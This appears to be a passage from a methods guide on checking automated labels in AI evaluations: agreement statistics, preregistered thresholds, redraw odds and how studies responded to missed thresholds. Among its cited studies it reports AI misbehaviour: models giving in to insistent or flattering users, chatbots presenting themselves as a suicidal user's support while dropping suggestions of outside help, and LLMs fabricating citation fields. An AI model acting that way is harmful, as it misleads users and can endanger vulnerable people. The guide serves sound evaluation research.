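*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) reports alpha before and after adjudication. The study tested how 60 models respond when a user insists, begs or flatters, and its codebook has 17 codes for how a model holds its position or gives in. Parikh and two student assistants each coded the same 50 transcripts. Alpha among the three was 0.46, compared with 0.66 among six LLMs that used the same codebook. Parikh then reviewed all three sets of human labels where they differed from the LLMs', accepting 113 marks and ruling out 73. Human alpha rose to 0.79.

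Parikh says the higher figure largely measures how consistent one person's rulings were. The three people hadn't become more reliable. At least three of the six LLMs had already proposed 112 of the 113 accepted marks, so the rulings also brought the human labels closer to the automated ones. Agreement between the adjudicated labels and the LLMs' majority was 0.83, which Parikh calls partly circular.

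Parikh does offer some evidence that the rulings corrected real omissions, but only for two of the 17 codes. One assistant, who never saw the LLMs' marks, coded the transcripts after Parikh had adjudicated Parikh's own labels. On the two codes where adjudication had added the most labels, kappa between Parikh and this assistant rose from 0.33 to 0.83 and from 0.26 to 0.80.

The rulings also reversed the result of a separate test of whether an LLM agrees with the other human coders at least about as well as the person it would replace. Four of the six LLMs passed against the original human labels, and none passed against the adjudicated ones. Adjudication had made the people agree with each other more, which raised the level of agreement the LLMs had to match. It is a good idea to publish both sets of labels, because readers who saw only one set would have drawn the opposite conclusion from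 those who saw only the other.

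## Why fix the thresholds before coding, and what must be written down?

In the refusal example, the same 100 responses gave a precision of 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the rule for settling disagreements. A team that sees its results before choosing the rule or the threshold can often find a combination that passes. It can also keep drawing new samples until one passes by luck.

### What a redraw does to the odds

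Suppose 85% of the labels in a class are right and the team requires a precision of 0.90. The class ought to miss. On a sample of 50, however, it passes if at least 45 labels are right, which allows up to 5 errors. The binomial formula adds up the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 errors:

P(pass) = Σ C(50,k) × 0.15^k × 0.85^(50−k) = 0.219, for k from 0 to 5

Here C(50,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 50 labels are wrong. The class passes by luck 22% of the time.

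Now suppose the team may draw up to three samples and report the first that passes. The class then fails only if all three samples fail, which has a probability of 0.781³, or 0.476, so it passes 52% of the time. With up to five samples, it would pass 71% of the time. Readers can't tell from the published figure how many samples the team drew, because 46 correct labels out of 50 look the same whether they came from the first sample or the third.

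The harm comes from hiding the samples that failed, not from coding more responses. If the team had planned three samples of 50 from the start and pooled them, the class would have passed only 5% of the time. *VERDICT* (2026), which describes a system for reading drawings of molecules in scientific papers, used two separate samples of 200 labels this way. It reports both samples and the pooled precision, which was 99.5% for the system's best grade of label and 95.8% for the next. The number of samples still has to be fixed beforehand, because a team that stops as soon as one sample passes gives the class the same 22% chance of passing.

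Alpha can also pass its threshold by luck. If two coders would disagree on 12% of all responses and the labels split evenly between two classes, their true alpha is 0.76. In an evenly split sample of 100, they reach 0.800 if they disagree on at most 10 responses, which happens about a third of the time.

### Second chances without a new sample

A team can get the same benefit from one sample by choosing the statistic, the classes or the adjudication rule after seeing the results. The options all use the same responses, so trying two of them usually gives less than two independent chances to meet the threshold. But trying them requires no extra coding, and a team can do it in good faith without noticing that it is choosing the option with the best result.

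A threshold is ambiguous unless the plan names the statistic it applies to. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compares disaster reports written by people and by LLMs. Its plan required an automated judge's "agreement" with a person to be at least 0.7 on 100 items, but didn't name the statistic. All four judges passed on raw agreement, but only one passed on Cohen's kappa. Kumar reports both because the scoring code, written before the annotation, used raw agreement, while some notes from the same period used kappa.

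The choice of classes can matter as much. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) studied which mental health treatments LLMs recommend. Pairs of coders decided whether each response recommended a treatment, advised against it, mentioned it neutrally or did some mixture of these. Alpha was 0.61 for the four classes, which is below both conventional thresholds, but 0.84 for the yes-or-no question of whether the response advised against the treatment, which is above both. Flathers and colleagues had set their thresholds for the yes-or-no question before the final coding, so they weren't free to pick whichever grouping looked better.

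Reviewing only the disputed labels can also raise agreement but can't lower it. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, the automated classifier's precision was 70% after the first round of human coding. A second review of the 13 disputed outputs, showing only the relevant passage, reversed 10 of the human judgements and raised precision to 95%. The second review was reasonable, since 11 of the disputes arose because the annotator had stopped reading before reaching that passage. But it would also have turned a fail into a pass if the threshold had been 90%. The paper reports both rounds, so readers can decide how much weight to give the correction.

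### Good labels can miss

With a fixed threshold, a class that meets the standard can also fail the test. If the true precision is exactly 0.90, a sample of 50 has more than 5 errors 38% of the time. A larger sample helps with classes that are clearly above or below the threshold, but not with this one, because its result is about as likely to fall on either side at any sample size.

A team can guard against lucky passes by requiring the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval to reach 0.90, instead of the precision itself. This happens only when the observed precision exceeds 0.90 by at least 1.96 standard errors. With n responses, the standard error at a true precision of 0.90 is √(0.90 × 0.10 / n), or 0.3/√n. The required precision is therefore:

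0.90 + 1.96 × 0.3/√n = 0.90 + 0.588/√n

For 50 responses this comes to 0.983. Since 49 out of 50 is only 0.98, nothing short of 50 out of 50 will pass.

| | 50 responses | 100 responses | 200 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observed precision must reach 0.90** | | | |
| Correct labels needed | 45 | 90 | 180 |
| True precision 0.85: passes on one sample | 22% | 10% | 3% |
| True precision 0.85: passes on one of up to three | 52% | 27% | 7% |
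| True precision 0.90: fails | 38% | 42% | 44% |
| True precision 0.95: fails | 4% | 1% | Under 1% |
| **Lower end of the interval must reach 0.90** | | | |
| Correct labels needed | 50 | 96 | 189 |
| True precision 0.95: fails | 92% | 56% | 30% |

Under the stricter rule, a class with a true precision of 0.90 or less passes less than 3% of the time at each of these sample sizes. But good classes need large samples to pass reliably. A class with a true precision of 0.95 needs about 250 coded responses for an 80% chance of passing, and one with a true precision of 0.93 needs more than 700. A team that can code only 50 responses per class should not adopt the stricter rule, because even good classes would be likely to fail.

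Some real samples are large enough to pass this rule, and others are not. *When AI Becomes Routine* (2026), a study of Korean commentary on the board game Go, reports a precision of 0.967 on 150 items, with an interval from 0.924 to 0.986, which would pass. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) planned samples of either 30 or 8 items for each combination of agent, date and detection method. Even if every label were right, the lower end of the interval would be 0.89 for 30 items and 0.68 for 8. Samples of these sizes can reveal that a detector is badly wrong, but they can't establish a precision of 0.90 for any single combination.

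These numbers refer to the class being tested, not the whole sample, which may contain very few cases of that class. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a random sample of 100 outputs contains only about two clear defects.

Unequal weights increase the number of responses needed. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is to square the sum of the weights and divide by the sum of the squared weights. In the earlier two-model example, 50 responses had a weight of 18 and 50 had a weight of 2, which gives 1,000²/16,400, so the 100 coded responses gave about as precise an estimate as 61 equally weighted ones. The loss can be far worse. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which extracts reports of pregnancy and fetal harm from police accounts of car crashes, considered reading only 15 accounts from one part of its data. A single mislabelled account would then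 have had a weight above 300 and dominated the estimated error rate.

### Several thresholds at once

With the running example's three classes, a team that sets a threshold for alpha and one for each class's precision has four tests to pass. If the tests are independent and the team has a 90% chance of passing each, its chance of passing all four is 0.90⁴, or about 66%. To have a 90% chance of passing all four, it would need a 97.4% chance on each.

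The tests are rarely independent, since careless coders would spoil several results at once. If the results tend to rise and fall together, the chance of passing all four is between 66% and 90%. Adding tests doesn't make bad labels more likely to be accepted as long as every test must pass, but it would make acceptance much more likely if the team could drop a test afterwards. The protocol should therefore state whether missing the threshold in one class affects the whole set of labels or only that class.

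### What the protocol must state

A protocol is the written plan for the check. This is what one might contain for the running example:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Classes | Refused, partly complied and complied, as defined in version 1.0 of the codebook |
| Sampling frame | The list of all 10,000 responses and their automated labels |
| Sample and seed | 50 responses for each model and label, or all of them if there are fewer; seed 4127 |
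| Coders | Two named people who did not write the labeller's instructions; a third adjudicates |
| Formulas | Ordinal alpha, weighted to the full data; precision, weighted by each model's share of the label |
| What each threshold governs | Alpha of 0.800 between the coders' original codes; precision of 0.90 against the adjudicated labels for "refused" and "complied"; no threshold for "partly complied" |
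| Estimate or lower bound | The estimate for alpha; the lower end of the 95% interval for precision |
| "Unsure" | Counts as a wrong automated label if adjudication doesn't resolve it |
| Consequence of a miss | Publish the result, keep the class out of the headline findings, and draw no replacement sample |

The seed is the number that starts a random number generator. Anyone with the same seed, list and program can draw the same sample, and so can tell if the team departed from the plan by drawing another. This check does little good if the team can try several seeds and publish only one.

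Writing down who the coders will be lets readers see whether a study later switched to a different kind of evidence. The registered plan for *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) was to compare an LLM's labels with a set coded by hand, but the study compared them with a second LLM's labels. Agreement between two LLMs shows that they apply the codebook similarly, but people might apply it differently.

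"An alpha of at least 0.80" is also ambiguous unless the protocol states whose labels are compared. *Structural Dependence, Imitation or Herding?* (2026), a simulation of how news outlets influence one another, required an alpha of at least 0.80 across three runs of the same LLM on the same 300 articles. No person checked a sample. The paper acknowledges that this alpha measures consistency, not validity. The same floor for two human coders would have tested whether people agreed with each other on the labels.

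For an ordinal scale, the protocol must also name the version of the statistic. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) had two outside coders score texts from 0 to 2. It used linear-weighted kappa as the primary measure and also reported unweighted kappa, AC1 and other measures. It specified in advance that the lower score would stand if a disagreement remained unresolved and no third adjudicator was available, a case that is easily forgotten.

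A threshold can set conditions on both the estimate and its interval. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), which tests whether clearer instructions make LLM judges agree more, counts a change in alpha only if it is at least 0.05 and its interval excludes zero. The first condition rules out changes too small to matter, and the second rules out many that could be due to chance.

How "unsure" labels are counted can decide whether a threshold is met. *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) evaluated rules for removing training problems that overlap with the questions in mathematics tests. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of problems and could mark a pair as uncertain. On the first part of the data, one removal rule had a weighted precision of 0.95 if uncertain pairs were left out and 0.81 if they counted as errors, so it would have met a target of 0.90 only if they were left out. On the second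 part, the figures were 0.98 and 0.94. Xin had preregistered a target of 0.90 for choosing among a different group of rules, and avoided this ambiguity by specifying that every uncertain pair would count as an error.

Xin also decided in advance to report a failure to meet the target and not relax it. In *Structural Dependence, Imitation or Herding?*, a variable that was still below the floor after one revision became exploratory, meaning that the study could use it to suggest ideas but not to support its main conclusions. A middle course like this makes a miss less costly, so there is less temptation to explain it away. (The next section covers what studies did after real misses.)

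No published AI evaluation appears to have set thresholds in advance for both alpha and weighted precision. Xin set a threshold for weighted precision but reported only raw agreement between the reviewers. Flathers and colleagues required an alpha of at least 0.80 to continue without revising their coding guide and at least 0.67 to continue after revising it, but set no threshold for precision. *L2-Bench* had targets for kappa and recall. Each of these designs is incomplete because neither alpha nor precision can replace the other.

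### Public registration and private freezing

A protocol kept in a team's own folder helps the team stay honest but gives outsiders little evidence that it was fixed before coding. *Preregistration*, a chapter of an online guide for researchers, distinguishes the protocol (the plan itself) from its registration (an entry in a public registry). It recommends a time-stamped, read-only registration and advises against self-hosting the document. The Open Science Framework (OSF) offers a free registry of this kind.

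The time stamp proves that the plan existed on a certain date, but not that coding hadn't begun. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) registered the protocol for *Frontier Lag*, their audit of how academic papers describe the AI models they test, with OSF. They note that its time stamp predates the posting of the manuscript. For a threshold, it is more useful to compare the time stamp with the day the coders started, so a team should publish that date too.

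Private freezing usually means saving a dated copy and, in many cases, computing a checksum, a short string of characters calculated from the file. If anyone alters the file, its checksum changes. Flathers and colleagues froze their lists of treatments with a set of checksums before running the models. Żatuchin's protocol for the brand-mention check also predates the coding, but Żatuchin mentions no public registration.

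A checksum proves when a file existed only if someone outside the team recorded it at the time, as can happen when the team posts it publicly before coding. If the team publishes the checksum along with the results, readers still have to take the team's word for the dates. Version-control dates aren't much better, since they normally come from the author's own computer.

Freezing also can't reveal what a team left out. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports*, a textbook chapter on evaluating treatments, points out that without trial registries nobody would know that some unpublished trials had taken place. A team could likewise freeze three validation protocols with three different seeds and publish only the one that passed. Every file would be authentic, but readers wouldn't know about the other two protocols unless they were in a public registry.

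### When the plan has to change

Few teams follow their plans exactly. *Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) defines a deviation as any difference between what researchers said they would do and what they did. It cites a review of 27 preregistered psychology studies, 93% of which had at least one deviation. Of the studies with deviations, 89% didn't report all of them and 36% reported none. Inconsistencies are most common in data collection, statistical models and the exclusion of data, according to *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024). In a label check, these correspond to the sample, the formula and the treatment of "unsure".

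Some deviations from the plan are unavoidable. In *L2-Bench*, only 60% of the items received the planned minimum of three ratings, which made some of the registered statistics impractical. The paper suggests that future studies release items in small batches and open the next batch only when the current one has enough raters. This would produce a smaller set of fully rated items, which is more useful than a large set with only one or two ratings per item.

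Researchers disagree about how much freedom a plan should leave. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), a post on a philosophy of statistics blog, endorses the view that preregistration helps readers judge a test's severity. A test is severe if a false claim would probably have failed it. In the opening example, the claim that precision is at least 0.90 is false and fails 78% of the time on one sample. If the team may draw three samples, the claim fails only 48% of the time, so a pass is much weaker evidence.

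*When and how to deviate from a preregistration* (2024) takes a similar view but accepts that deviating can be the right choice, for instance when the plan lacked information or an untested assumption proved false. It asks researchers to consider how each change affects the severity of the test and the validity of the conclusion. Rubin (2025) objects to the popular slogan that a preregistration is "a plan, not a prison". Rubin argues that if researchers may change the procedure in response to the sample, the test's error rate rises by an unknown amount, and its severity is no easier to judge than without preregistration.

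Rubin's objection is strong against changes made after the team has seen the reference labels. If the team would have switched adjudication rules after a miss, the true chance of a lucky pass is more than 22%, and nobody can say how much more. The objection has less force against changes made before anyone has seen a label. If a coder falls ill and an equally trained one takes over before coding starts, the chance of a lucky pass stays the same. The report of a deviation should therefore include its date and what the team knew by then.

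If a team changes a rule later, it can also publish the result under the original rule. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned for an independent third reviewer to settle disagreements between the two coders, but an LLM directed by one of the coders did so instead. The study's estimate that 52.5% of abstracts make claims about AI in general depends on those labels. Gringras and Salahshoor disclose the change and report that the estimate would have been 50.2% with one coder's labels and 58.6% with the other's. Readers can see that the change of adjudicator could have moved the estimate by several points but is unlikely to have created the finding.

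Willroth and Atherton offer a table for reporting deviations, with one row for each. After consulting journal editors, they added a section for "unregistered steps", which the plan left ambiguous and the researchers had to decide later. Kumar's unnamed agreement statistic is an example. The editors had little objection to openly reported deviations. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), the 34 who answered rated the effect of such a deviation on their view of a paper at 3.3 on average, compared with 1.3 for a deviation discovered by reviewers.

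### Do thresholds punish honest ambiguity?

A team that knows it must reach an alpha of 0.800 has a reason to write an easy codebook. For example, it could adopt a mechanical rule, like the earlier one about "I can't", or merge partial compliance with full compliance. A team that keeps a difficult class, such as partial capitulation in *Beyond Social Pressure*, may code it carefully and still fall short, and a fixed threshold would not distinguish that result from the work of two careless coders.

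The objection is correct that passing the threshold can't show that a codebook is good. Fixing the threshold in advance doesn't solve this problem, and may make it worse if the team then simplifies the classes to be surer of passing. The best protection is to justify the classes by the research question before calculating any agreement figures. Flathers and colleagues did this for their yes-or-no grouping. They argued that a user who asks for options may take even a neutral mention of a treatment as a recommendation, so the important distinction is whether the response advises against it. They also published the lower agreement figure for all four classes.

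But ambiguity is a weak reason for having no threshold at all. If two people can't agree on which responses partly comply, a published count of partial compliance is unreliable even if the coders did nothing wrong. Missing the threshold is an accurate sign of this, provided that readers don't take it as a judgment of the coders' effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the related point that no universal kappa threshold "converts a set of labels into truth".

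A low figure can also show where the problem is. In *When AI Becomes Routine*, kappa was between 0.72 and 0.89 for most codes but 0.42 for "frictional uptake", in which a commentator voices doubt about the AI's analysis or treats it with reserve. A case-by-case review of the eight disagreements found that in six, the lead coder had applied the code and the second coder hadn't. Five of those six involved two of the code's four subtypes. The second coder spoke Korean but didn't know Go, so the cause could be the definitions or the coder's lack of expertise. A team can fix either before the next study.

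If the team expects a class to be hard to code, it can set a lower threshold for that class before coding starts, give its reasons, and limit what it will conclude from the class. It can also add "ambiguous" as a class and report how often the coders use it. It shouldn't wait for the results before deciding that a class was too ambiguous for a threshold, because every class that misses its threshold will then look ambiguous.

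## What have AI studies done after missing a threshold?

A team that misses a threshold can't fully trust its labels, and its study usually depends on them. It can revise the rules and test again, drop or merge classes, keep the labels and limit its claims, or look for another kind of check. Seven studies from 2026 did one or more of these. All seven disclosed what had gone wrong, but this is weak evidence of how common disclosure is, because a study that hid a miss couldn't appear on the list.

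### Revising the rules and testing again

Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi let people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. In *What Prediction Markets Can See*, Adegbenro (2026) asked why some events in Africa and Latin America become contracts while others, such as the civil war in Sudan, hardly appear, and proposed that platforms prefer events whose outcome outsiders can settle without much dispute. To test this, the study scored 451 items on three ordinal dimensions of how easy they are to settle. A model applied scoring rules that people had designed, and human coders scored some items blind as a benchmark.

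One dimension failed its human benchmark with an alpha of 0.417. Adegbenro revised the codebook and retested the dimension on 24 new items, and it passed with an alpha of 0.772. The study's primary score still excludes that dimension and uses only the other two, whose human benchmarks reached 0.97 and 0.92.

That was wise, because 24 items are too few to measure agreement precisely. If two coders disagreed on 3 of 24 responses, and the responses were split evenly between two classes, alpha would be about 0.76, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1. The interval for an ordinal dimension would be somewhat different. Leaving the dimension out means the score no longer covers one of the three things the study set out to measure.

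A second test like this differs from a redraw in what happens between the tests and in what readers learn, although in both cases the team fails, codes new items and passes.

| | Redraw | Openly reported second test |
|---|---|---|
| What changes between the tests | Only the sample | The codebook or the labeller, and the sample |
| Why the result might improve | Luck | The revision, or luck |
| What readers see | The pass | Both results and the revision |
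| Number of attempts | Unknown | Stated |

Even when both tests are reported, a class with a 22% chance of passing one test has a 39% chance of passing at least one of two if the revision achieved nothing. But readers who know about the first test can allow for this and require a stronger result from the second. They would have good reason to credit the revision for a rise in alpha from 0.417 to 0.772, but much less reason if alpha had risen from 0.79 to 0.81.

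The new items must also have played no part in the revision, because coders may remember how they settled the old ones, and the revised rules will fit those items particularly well. The automated labeller also has to label the data again under the new rules, which is easy to forget. Otherwise the passing alpha applies to a different codebook from the one used to produce the labels.

Adegbenro was equally strict about the study's main hypothesis. Among 131 civic events, the third that were easiest to settle became contracts 10.1 percentage points more often than the third that were hardest. That was half the margin fixed beforehand, and the p-value in a related test was 0.056. All the estimates were in the predicted direction, but Adegbenro counts the test as a failure, arguing that preregistration is meant to stop researchers from turning a near miss into a pass. Adegbenro adds that the sample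 was large enough to reliably detect only effects about one and a half times the size of the one observed, so the failure isn't evidence that ease of settlement has no effect.

### Planning for a first miss

Flathers and colleagues, who studied the mental health treatments that LLMs recommend, had planned a second test. Before coding began, they split 300 responses into a development set of 100, which they could use to find problems in the coding guide, and a frozen test set of 200. Two of eight coders labelled each response.

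After the development round missed its threshold, the team made three dated changes to the guide before anyone worked on the frozen set. One change explained how to label a treatment that a response mentions but doesn't recommend for now. The others covered laboratory tests and what counts as advice to consult a professional.

| Alpha between the coders | Development set (100) | Frozen test set (200) |
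|---|---|---|
| Does the response advise against the treatment? | 0.771 | 0.837 |
| All four classes | 0.574 | 0.614 |

The new guide may not have caused the improvement, since the two sets contain different responses. Most disagreements in the development round were between "recommended" and "neutral", and these can't have lowered the 0.771, because both labels count as not advising against the treatment. The 0.837 is a fair figure whatever caused the improvement, because the team tested the final guide only once on the frozen set, and nobody had used those responses to write the guide. The team also compared the LLM's labels with the coders' labels on that set only once. Alpha was 0.835 for the yes-or-no question and 0.671 for the four classes, about as high as between the coders.

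The design has two drawbacks. The team used a third of the double-coded responses for development, so those don't count towards the final figures. And once the team has used the frozen set, it can't test another revision without coding new responses. The second drawback mattered for a separate field that recorded whether a response told the user to consult a professional. The team had clarified the field's definition after the development round, but alpha between the coders on the frozen set was still only 0.39. Coders marked 74% of the responses as giving this advice, while the LLM marked 85%.

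Flathers and colleagues kept that field, for which they had set no threshold. They report that 85% of all 35,055 responses advised consulting a professional, which is probably an overestimate. They list the field's modest reliability among the study's limitations and attribute the low alpha to how common the advice is. That partly explains it, but the coders also disagreed on 23% of the responses, compared with 7% for the field that recorded disclaimers such as "I'm not a doctor".

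### Dropping the fields that fail

A team that has no time for a second test can leave labels that missed the threshold out of its analysis. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. In each, a simulated user disclosed thoughts of suicide and then turned down every suggestion to seek outside help. The main outcome was the number of refusals before the chatbot stopped suggesting it.

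An LLM also labelled the content of each reply in more than 25 fields. One member of the team coded 100 replies without seeing the LLM's labels or knowing which chatbot had written each reply. The study analysed only relevant fields with a kappa above 0.60, which left ten, with kappas from 0.68 to 0.88. The fields below the threshold included the type of person or service the chatbot suggested (0.54) and whether it accepted the user's wish to talk only to the chatbot (0.28).

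Dropping a field keeps its errors out of the results but leaves its question unanswered. One of the most important things a study like this could measure is whether a chatbot goes along with a suicidal user's wish to talk to nobody else. The kappa for that field was 0.28, too low for the study to answer the question. Leaving the field out was right, but a reader who sees only the ten fields that passed might not notice that it's missing. The study's table of agreement figures lists only those ten, and the text names failed fields only as examples, so it isn't clear how many failed. The study also had no registered protocol, so readers can't check that the team chose the 0.60 threshold before it saw the kappas.

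Keeping only the fields that score well tends to make them look more reliable than they are. With 100 replies, a field whose true kappa is 0.55 would exceed 0.60 about a quarter of the time. If a team tests many fields, a few of those it keeps will probably have passed by luck, and their published kappas will be too high.

Of the ten fields, the one for whether the chatbot presented itself as the user's source of support had the lowest kappa, 0.68 (rough 95% interval 0.54 to 0.82). An important finding depends on this field. Among the 17 chatbots, those that gave up sooner on outside help more often presented themselves as the user's support (rank correlation -0.80). Nepal and colleagues had three other LLMs code a sample of 200 replies, and the three models differed widely on this field.

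| LLM | Replies coded as presenting the chatbot as the user's support | Correlation with the study's ranking of chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 (used in the study) | 35.0% | |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.0% | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 23.2% | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.5% | 0.51 |

Some of the gap comes from missing data, because the study excluded unreadable output for 69 of Claude's 200 replies and 36 of Gemini's. The correlations are also imprecise because there were only about 18 replies per chatbot. The field still passed its threshold, but it is much weaker evidence than the main outcome, which depends on whether a reply suggested outside help. The LLM and the human coder agreed on that with a kappa of 0.86.

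The study did use one failed field again, in a robustness check. The LLM found a possible suggestion of outside help in 209 replies that a different LLM had treated as containing none. Nepal and colleagues used the 0.54 field to describe the kinds of suggestion, such as being near other people, and stated that the field hadn't reached their standard. When they counted all 209 as real suggestions, no chatbot's average changed by more than 0.21 refusals. A failed field can be used safely in this way because the conclusion would be the same if its labels were wrong.

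### Merging classes

Merging two classes that coders confuse keeps every response in the analysis and gives up only the distinction between those two. It doesn't always raise alpha, however, because it lowers the disagreement expected by chance as well as the observed disagreement. The two pairs of coders in the earlier section on calculating alpha show both outcomes. Each pair disagreed on 12 of 100 responses. Pair A's disagreements all involved "partly complied", while pair B's were all between "refused" and "complied". Here is what happens if the team merges "partly complied" with "complied":

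| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with three classes | 12 | 12 |
| Nominal alpha with three classes | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Disagreements after merging | 6 | 12 |
| Alpha after merging | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Merging the classes removes half of pair A's disagreements and none of pair B's. A team that has seen where its coders disagree will naturally choose a merger that raises alpha, so the new alpha will be too high if it is calculated from the same labels. Testing the merged classes on new responses avoids this.

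Gringras and Salahshoor audited how academic papers describe the AI models they test. Agreement on their twelve task classes was 0.692, below a floor of 0.75, so they merged the twelve into ten. This modest change keeps most of the original distinctions. The merged grouping is still weaker evidence than one chosen beforehand, like the yes-or-no question in the mental health study, because it was prompted by the miss.

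How much merging classes weakens a study depends on what the study claims. A team can merge partial with full compliance if it only wants to know how often models refuse, but not if it wants to know how often they give away half of a dangerous answer. In either case, it should publish the agreement figure for the original classes so that other researchers can see which distinction their own coders may find difficult.

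### Disclosing a broken rule

Gringras and Salahshoor also disclose a more serious problem. Their registered protocol required them to halt if agreement on one field was below 0.80. Agreement was 0.681, but their check for this gave 0.896, so they continued.

Because of the disclosure, readers know to be cautious about that field. But it can't replace the halt, which would have made the team fix the problem before the labels entered the analysis. The gap between 0.681 and 0.80 is also too wide to call a near miss.

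The case shows that a threshold works only if the score compared with it is calculated correctly. Before labeling starts, a team can run the check on labels with known poor agreement and confirm that they fail. After labeling, a second person can recalculate the score from the original labels. Either step takes an hour or two, much less time than fixing a mistake found after the analysis is finished.

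The change of adjudicator described in the previous section affects the main result, that 52.5% of abstracts make claims about AI in general. The higher of the two single-coder figures, 58.6%, is just outside the published 95% interval of 47.3% to 57.9%, so the interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty about whose labels to use. The finding that roughly half of abstracts generalise in this way still holds, but the results don't establish that a majority do, because the interval starts below 50%.

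### Passing on one statistic and missing on another

Kumar's plan required an LLM judge to reach 0.7 "agreement" with a person on 100 items but didn't name the statistic. The four judges decided whether each of 15 kinds of information was present, partly present or absent in a disaster report, and the number of judges that pass depends on the statistic used.

| Judge | Raw agreement | Linear-weighted kappa | Unweighted kappa |
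|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.790 | 0.627 | 0.592 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.828 | 0.668 | 0.617 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 0.856 | 0.715 | 0.681 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.910 | 0.806 | 0.799 |
| Judges at 0.7 or above | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Raw agreement was a very easy test here. The person gave the same label to 72 of the 100 items, so a judge that gave every item that label would have passed with an agreement of 0.72, despite a kappa of zero. The raw agreement result is therefore almost no evidence of whether the judges can tell the three labels apart. Weighted kappa is arguably appropriate because the labels have a natural order, but Kumar used it only as a sensitivity check.

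Kumar reports all of these figures and limits the conclusions to match, which is the best response once the results are in. The study treats Gemini's labels as better supported than Luna's, which were the main check on whether the findings held for other disasters. Luna's kappa was 0.762 on reports written by professionals but only 0.470 on reports written by LLMs. A study that compares the two kinds of report needs reliable labels for both, and a single overall figure would not have shown the gap between them.

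The choice of judge also changes which reports score higher. For a 2019 cyclone, Gemini gave the best set of LLM reports a completeness score of 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821, a difference well within the margin of error. Luna scored them 0.819 and 0.845. Gemini's ranking may deserve more weight because Gemini met the threshold on every statistic, but that result is based on labels from one person, Kumar, who had also approved the list of 15 kinds of information.

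### Keeping the labels after a near miss

A team can also keep labels that miss the threshold, if it checks which of its results depend on them. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested how accurately three LLMs with web search write bibliography entries. Kappa between its automated labels and a human coder's was 0.67, below a threshold of 0.70. The team kept the labels and tested how sensitive its results were to them.

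With 521 coded fields, a rough 95% interval for kappa runs from 0.61 to 0.73, so the true value could be on either side of the threshold. Much of the disagreement concerned the entry type (for instance, whether a work is a journal article or a conference paper). Without that field, kappa was 0.77. This shows where the problem is, but it doesn't count as meeting the threshold, because leaving out the field with the most disagreement will usually raise kappa.

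The structure of the evaluation gives stronger reassurance, because the headline accuracy of 83.6% doesn't depend on the LLM judge. Fixed rules marked 93.6% of the fields as correct or missing, and the headline figure counts only the fields they marked correct. The judge classified only the remaining fields, as either partly correct, substituted from another source, or fabricated.

Other results depend on the judge's labels, so the missed threshold should reduce confidence in them. The judge labelled 1.8% of all fields as fabricated, and GPT-5 had the highest rate, at 2.2%. Based on the published percentages, about a quarter of the fabricated labels were for entry types, a field on which the judge and the human coder often disagreed. The difference between fabricated and substituted values also matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, because a fabricated value means the model invented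 something, while a substituted one means it found the wrong record.

The human coder also had to choose from the same three labels as the judge, so neither could record that the rules had rejected a correct field. If every partly correct field should have counted as correct, accuracy would be 87.1%. That is the largest effect this error could have, not an estimate of its actual effect, and it would not change the study's main conclusions.

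This approach works when the doubtful labels have a small, separate role, which they don't in most AI evaluations. For example, if an automated labeller decides whether each response is a refusal, the refusal rate comes entirely from its labels, so doubts about the labels apply to the whole result.

### Replacing the human check with a second model

*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* registered a human check of its labels but didn't carry it out, so it had no human result to compare with a threshold. The study tested whether news about AI leads to posts that make claims about AI agents as a group on Moltbook, a social platform used mainly by AI agents. The LLM Qwen3.5-397B labelled the posts, and another LLM, Claude Sonnet, replaced the planned human coding.

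Claude labelled 50 posts that Qwen had marked as making a "strong claim" and 47 that it hadn't. A post counts as a strong claim if it expresses identification with AI agents as a group and contains at least two of three other elements.

| What the two models labelled | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Identifies with AI agents as a group | 0.72 |
| Claims that agents share a situation or fate | 0.70 |
| Distinguishes agents from others, such as AI companies | 0.52 |
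| Says what agents deserve, owe or face as a threat | 0.41 |
| Strong claim (derived from the four above) | 0.37 |

Agreement was lower on the combined label than on any of its four parts, since a disagreement about one part can change the combined label. Two of the parts would have met a threshold of 0.60, but the combined label would have fallen far below it. A team that builds its main outcome from several labels should therefore set a threshold for the outcome itself.

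Claude confirmed only 19 of Qwen's 50 strong claims and found no new ones, so it was the stricter coder in every disagreement. The paper suggests also checking Krippendorff's alpha because it is less sensitive to prevalence. But alpha is about 0.31 for these labels, even lower than kappa, because a consistent difference in strictness between coders lowers alpha more than kappa.

If Claude was right, Qwen's precision for strong claims was 0.38, and only about 30 of the 78 strong claims in the main analysis were real. If Qwen was right, Claude missed more than 60% of the strong claims it read. The hand-coded set was meant for checking which model was closer to the truth. The paper calls its replacement "a comparable check", but this can't be determined from how often the two models agree.

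To its credit, the study reports the kappa of 0.37 in its abstract and treats it as a limit on its detailed findings. It argues that its main comparison is safer because a stricter coder would find fewer strong claims in every kind of post, leaving the differences between them intact. That would hold if Qwen had over-labelled every kind of post at the same rate, but the check, with only 19 confirmed cases, is too small to show whether it did.

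A second model helps find the posts that people most need to read. Here the models disagreed on 31 posts, which one person could have coded in an hour or two. That person would also have needed to read some of the posts on which the models agreed, since both could have made the same mistake.

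## Are there better tests than fixed cut-offs?

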